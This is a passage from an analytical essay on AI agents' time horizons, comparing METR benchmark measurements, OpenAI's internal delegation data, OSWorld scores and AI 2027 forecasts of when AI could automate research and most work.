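Researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that the improvement could come from stronger models, from better choices or from both. Success rates differ enough between kinds of task for the choice of tasks to matter a lot. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of difficult coding tasks. If researchers delegated only the coding at first and later made monitoring 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.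 Monitoring had become a larger part of what agents do, according to The Rundown AI's account of an earlier OpenAI report, from September. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

The September report's success charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures do the same, the true success rates may be lower. But a task that needed human help could still count as a success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The agents completed a good deal of long work, but they often needed a person to correct them.

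If the middle of each range is taken as the task length, applying METR's curve to the October rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Faisal's figure for the leading models on benchmark tasks is about a work week, more than fifteen times longer. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on the time its own researchers would need, their familiarity with the work could explain much of the difference, since METR found that insiders were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. The comparison is rough, because the delegated tasks are not a random sample and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

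OpenAI is also an unusual workplace. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, far more than most employers would spend on tasks like answering email. In interviews, researchers there still criticised the agents' judgement.

These results support Ho's view that success on self-contained tasks doesn't carry over directly to real jobs. They are weaker evidence about why ten-minute tasks remain unautomated, because Ho's three tasks take people from two hours to several days and OpenAI's published rates are for tasks of at least two hours. To isolate the effect of context, researchers would have to give an AI the same short tasks with and without an insider's background knowledge. METR came close to this by comparing maintainers with contractors, but that comparison varied the people's knowledge, not the AI's.

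## What do growing horizons say about when AI could do most work?

Ho's essay for Epoch AI warns about extrapolating the doubling of time horizons to predict the year in which AI will manage tasks that take people a month or a year. The first reason Ho gives is that time horizons measured on software tasks may not hold for other work.

Ho's most extreme example is chess. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had pointed out that an analysis like METR's would give chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, and modern ones horizons of decades. The comparison depends on converting chess ratings into human thinking time, which Ho admits is speculative, and nobody knows how well a person would play after thinking for ten years. But some researchers once saw chess as a good stepping stone to AGI, and Ho asks whether the present focus on self-contained software tasks repeats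 their mistake. The parallel is imperfect because the models that do METR's tasks can also do other work, such as drafting a contract, while a chess program can only play chess.

Software is also a small part of the economy. By some measures, people can do only about 35% of tasks in the United States remotely, and software tasks are a smaller share. An AI that did all remote work perfectly would leave almost two thirds of tasks untouched.

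Ho found that time horizons differ widely even among computer tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple desktop computer tasks, people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best AI system in May 2025 scored 42.5%. By contrast, Ho noted that models could quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read. This is a weak example of a long horizon under METR's rule, because many people could split up the text and search it together.

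Ho expected the best OSWorld score to pass 85% by the end of 2025, but Aigazine reports a top score of 72.6% that December, from a system that combined GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5. By August 2026 the leading agent had reached 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 86%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The later scores are on a slightly different test, since XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems in it. Still, AI agents now have little trouble with two-minute computer tasks of this kind.

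AI still fails to complete most of the longer tasks in *OSWorld2.0*, a 2026 successor to *OSWorld*. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of them. It scored 54.8% with partial credit.

### A lower level or a slower rate?

A short horizon in some domain delays automation there, but the length of the delay depends on how fast the horizon grows. If a domain's horizon is 50 times shorter than software's and both double every four months, the domain is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years. If the domain's horizon doubles only every 20 months, it keeps falling further behind. A horizon needs about 11 doublings to grow from one minute to a 40-hour week, which takes less than four years at the faster rate and almost 19 years at the slower one.

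METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons and their growth rates from published scores on nine benchmarks. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. This makes the individual estimates noisy.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
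| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon, because longer videos were hardly more difficult | None |

METR found no domain in which time horizons were clearly growing slower than exponentially. It put computer use about two years behind the software and reasoning domains. Poor tools may explain part of that gap, since OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

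The study is much less informative about most jobs. METR notes that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmark tasks are also cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. And researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would over-represent fast-moving domains.

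In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Ho's essay, a reader expected scores to improve more slowly on benchmarks that track economic output more closely. Thomas Kwa, the study's author, predicted that such benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but would improve at similar rates. Ho's first reason postpones broad automation by a few years if Kwa is right, but could postpone it by decades if the reader is right.

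Computer use has improved roughly as Kwa predicted. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, the rise from 42.5% to 86% on two-minute tasks implies that the horizon grew from about 80 seconds to more than 11 minutes. That is three doublings in 15 months, or one every five months. But the gap between computer-use and software horizons has not obviously closed. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took 1.6 hours, Claude Opus 4.8's score would imply a horizon of 10 to 25 minutes, depending on the slope. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, already had a software horizon of about 12 hours, which is 30 to 70 times longer. These are crude estimates, and OSWorld is a benchmark with automatic scoring, so we can't conclude from them what will happen with messier work.

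### The trend since Ho's essay

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on tests relevant to AI research. The new test suite adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal, citing the technology publication The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and lists GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish tasks of about a work week.

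The two figures are consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a one-hour horizon, came out in late February 2025, a little over 18 months before the start of September 2026. A one-hour horizon that doubled every seven months would have reached about 6 hours by then. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 34 hours, which is much closer to a 40-hour week.

The faster rate was already visible in early 2026. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but growth among recent models was quicker. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. One of its projections had growth returning to the seven-month rate by the end of 2026, but the reported figures don't show that slowdown yet. METR has declined to fit a curve that levels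 off because, without any slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

Other evidence suggests that estimates of how fast horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at the current growth rate this would shift a forecast by only about four months. The growth rate itself could be wrong if METR had stronger people attempt its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

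*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours on unusual machine-learning problems, three times METR's figure. The growth rate is similar, with horizons doubling every 4.8 months. The benchmark uses AI estimates of how long the problems would take people.

Even forecasters who know these data well have underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest software horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and all of those tasks were estimated to take people more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. The work-week horizon reported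 in November is near the top of the January range and well below the March guess, though METR changed its tasks between the forecasts and the November result.

Cotra also doubts that "time horizon" means much beyond a few weeks. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide because each action depends on the one before. A month-long software project is fairly easy to divide, and a project that would take one person years nearly always has to be divided. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. But if it works even partly, going from weeks to years could be easier than going from minutes to hours.

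### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November tests included work that a program can't score, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

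The likely reason is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer rewards the successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer immediately. It's harder to apply when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Much of management has the same problem. This is a plausible mechanism for slower growth, which would support the reader who disagreed with Kwa.

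These tests measure how well AI performs at one date, however, and we can't infer from a score of zero on one date how fast AI is improving. Before 2025 the best agents also failed nearly all of METR's longest software tasks. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development.

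### From horizons to a date

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used horizons to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

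The method starts from the present horizon, assumes the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and calculates how long the doublings in between will take. The result depends heavily on whether the doubling time shrinks. For example, if the coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the one-hour horizon of February 2025 would have to double 11 times.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
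|---|---|---|
| Always 7 months | 6.4 years | Mid-2031 |
| Always 4 months | 3.7 years | Late 2028 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 2.3 years | Mid-2027 |

Under the last assumption, any number of future doublings fits into 40 months. Requiring a horizon of ten or a hundred years then delays the date by only a few months, so the date depends mostly on the assumption of acceleration.

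AI 2027's main curve accelerated in this way, and in 2025 it predicted longer horizons than models achieved. A reader in tdko's LessWrong thread pointed out that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the turn of the year, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would have been only a little over an hour.

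Ho thought the three limits on horizons partly explain why some researchers expect AGI much later than AI 2027 does. Each limit divides the horizon by some factor, and the delay is the time needed for enough doublings to make up that factor.

| Requirement | Horizon shrinks by | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4 times | 14 months | 7 months |
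| 95% success instead of 50% | 19 times | 30 months | 15 months |
| Matching an insider's speed, as in METR's contractor comparison | 5 to 18 times | 16 to 29 months | 8 to 15 months |
| Visual computer use instead of software | 40 to 100 times | 37 to 47 months | 19 to 24 months |

If the factors multiply, even the smaller figures for an AI that must do computer work with 95% reliability and an insider's knowledge add up to a delay of almost seven years at the old rate and about three and a half at the new one. Ho's limits therefore support a smaller delay now than when he wrote, as long as the other horizons grow as fast as software's. For AI 2027, the difference between domains has little effect on when a superhuman coder arrives, since it only has to write code, but a large effect on when AI could do most work.

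Ho also attributes the disagreement to the computing power needed for experiments. If AI researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, making everything else instantaneous would only double their speed. METR looked for such limits at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic had METR redact important evidence, so outsiders can't check these findings properly.

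*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says METR's estimate persuaded the AI 2027 team to bring their dates forward. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

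These forecasts no longer depend mainly on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the speed of research, researchers' reports of their own productivity and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Their simple extrapolations have the AI researcher arriving between July 2027 and mid-2028. But their previous model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as METR's estimate, and they haven't established why that model was wrong. Their evidence also comes mostly from AI research at one company, so extending the forecasts to all white-collar work raises Ho's question about domains again.

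### Naam's case against the extrapolations

The writer Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with METR horizons extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. AI 2027's original curve is more than 110 times too high for both.

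The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal 80% horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. By this measure, AI researchers at two leading companies had something like a ten-minute AI in the autumn of 2026.

Naam responds to the objection that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure to extrapolate from. If the slope is 1, a 50% horizon of a work week would imply an 80% horizon of about ten hours, which is still about 50 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also responds to the objection that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. A 33-fold lead would be five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate, which seems too large for companies whose models score so similarly on benchmarks.

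The remaining objection, which is stronger, is that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which halves its 80% horizon. If 19% are impossible, it needs to succeed at almost 99% of the others, and the horizon shrinks about 20-fold. A few impossible tasks could therefore make an 80% horizon measured on real work very short. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to them, and the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's published rates is still far short of a work week.

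Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, so the gap is widening. But OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks suggest faster growth. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, their rise between March and October implies that the 50% horizon doubled every four to five months, close to the benchmark trend. Both calculations cover only a few months, during which researchers changed what they delegated. For now, the workplace data are good evidence that horizons are shorter at work than on benchmarks, but poor evidence that they are growing more slowly.
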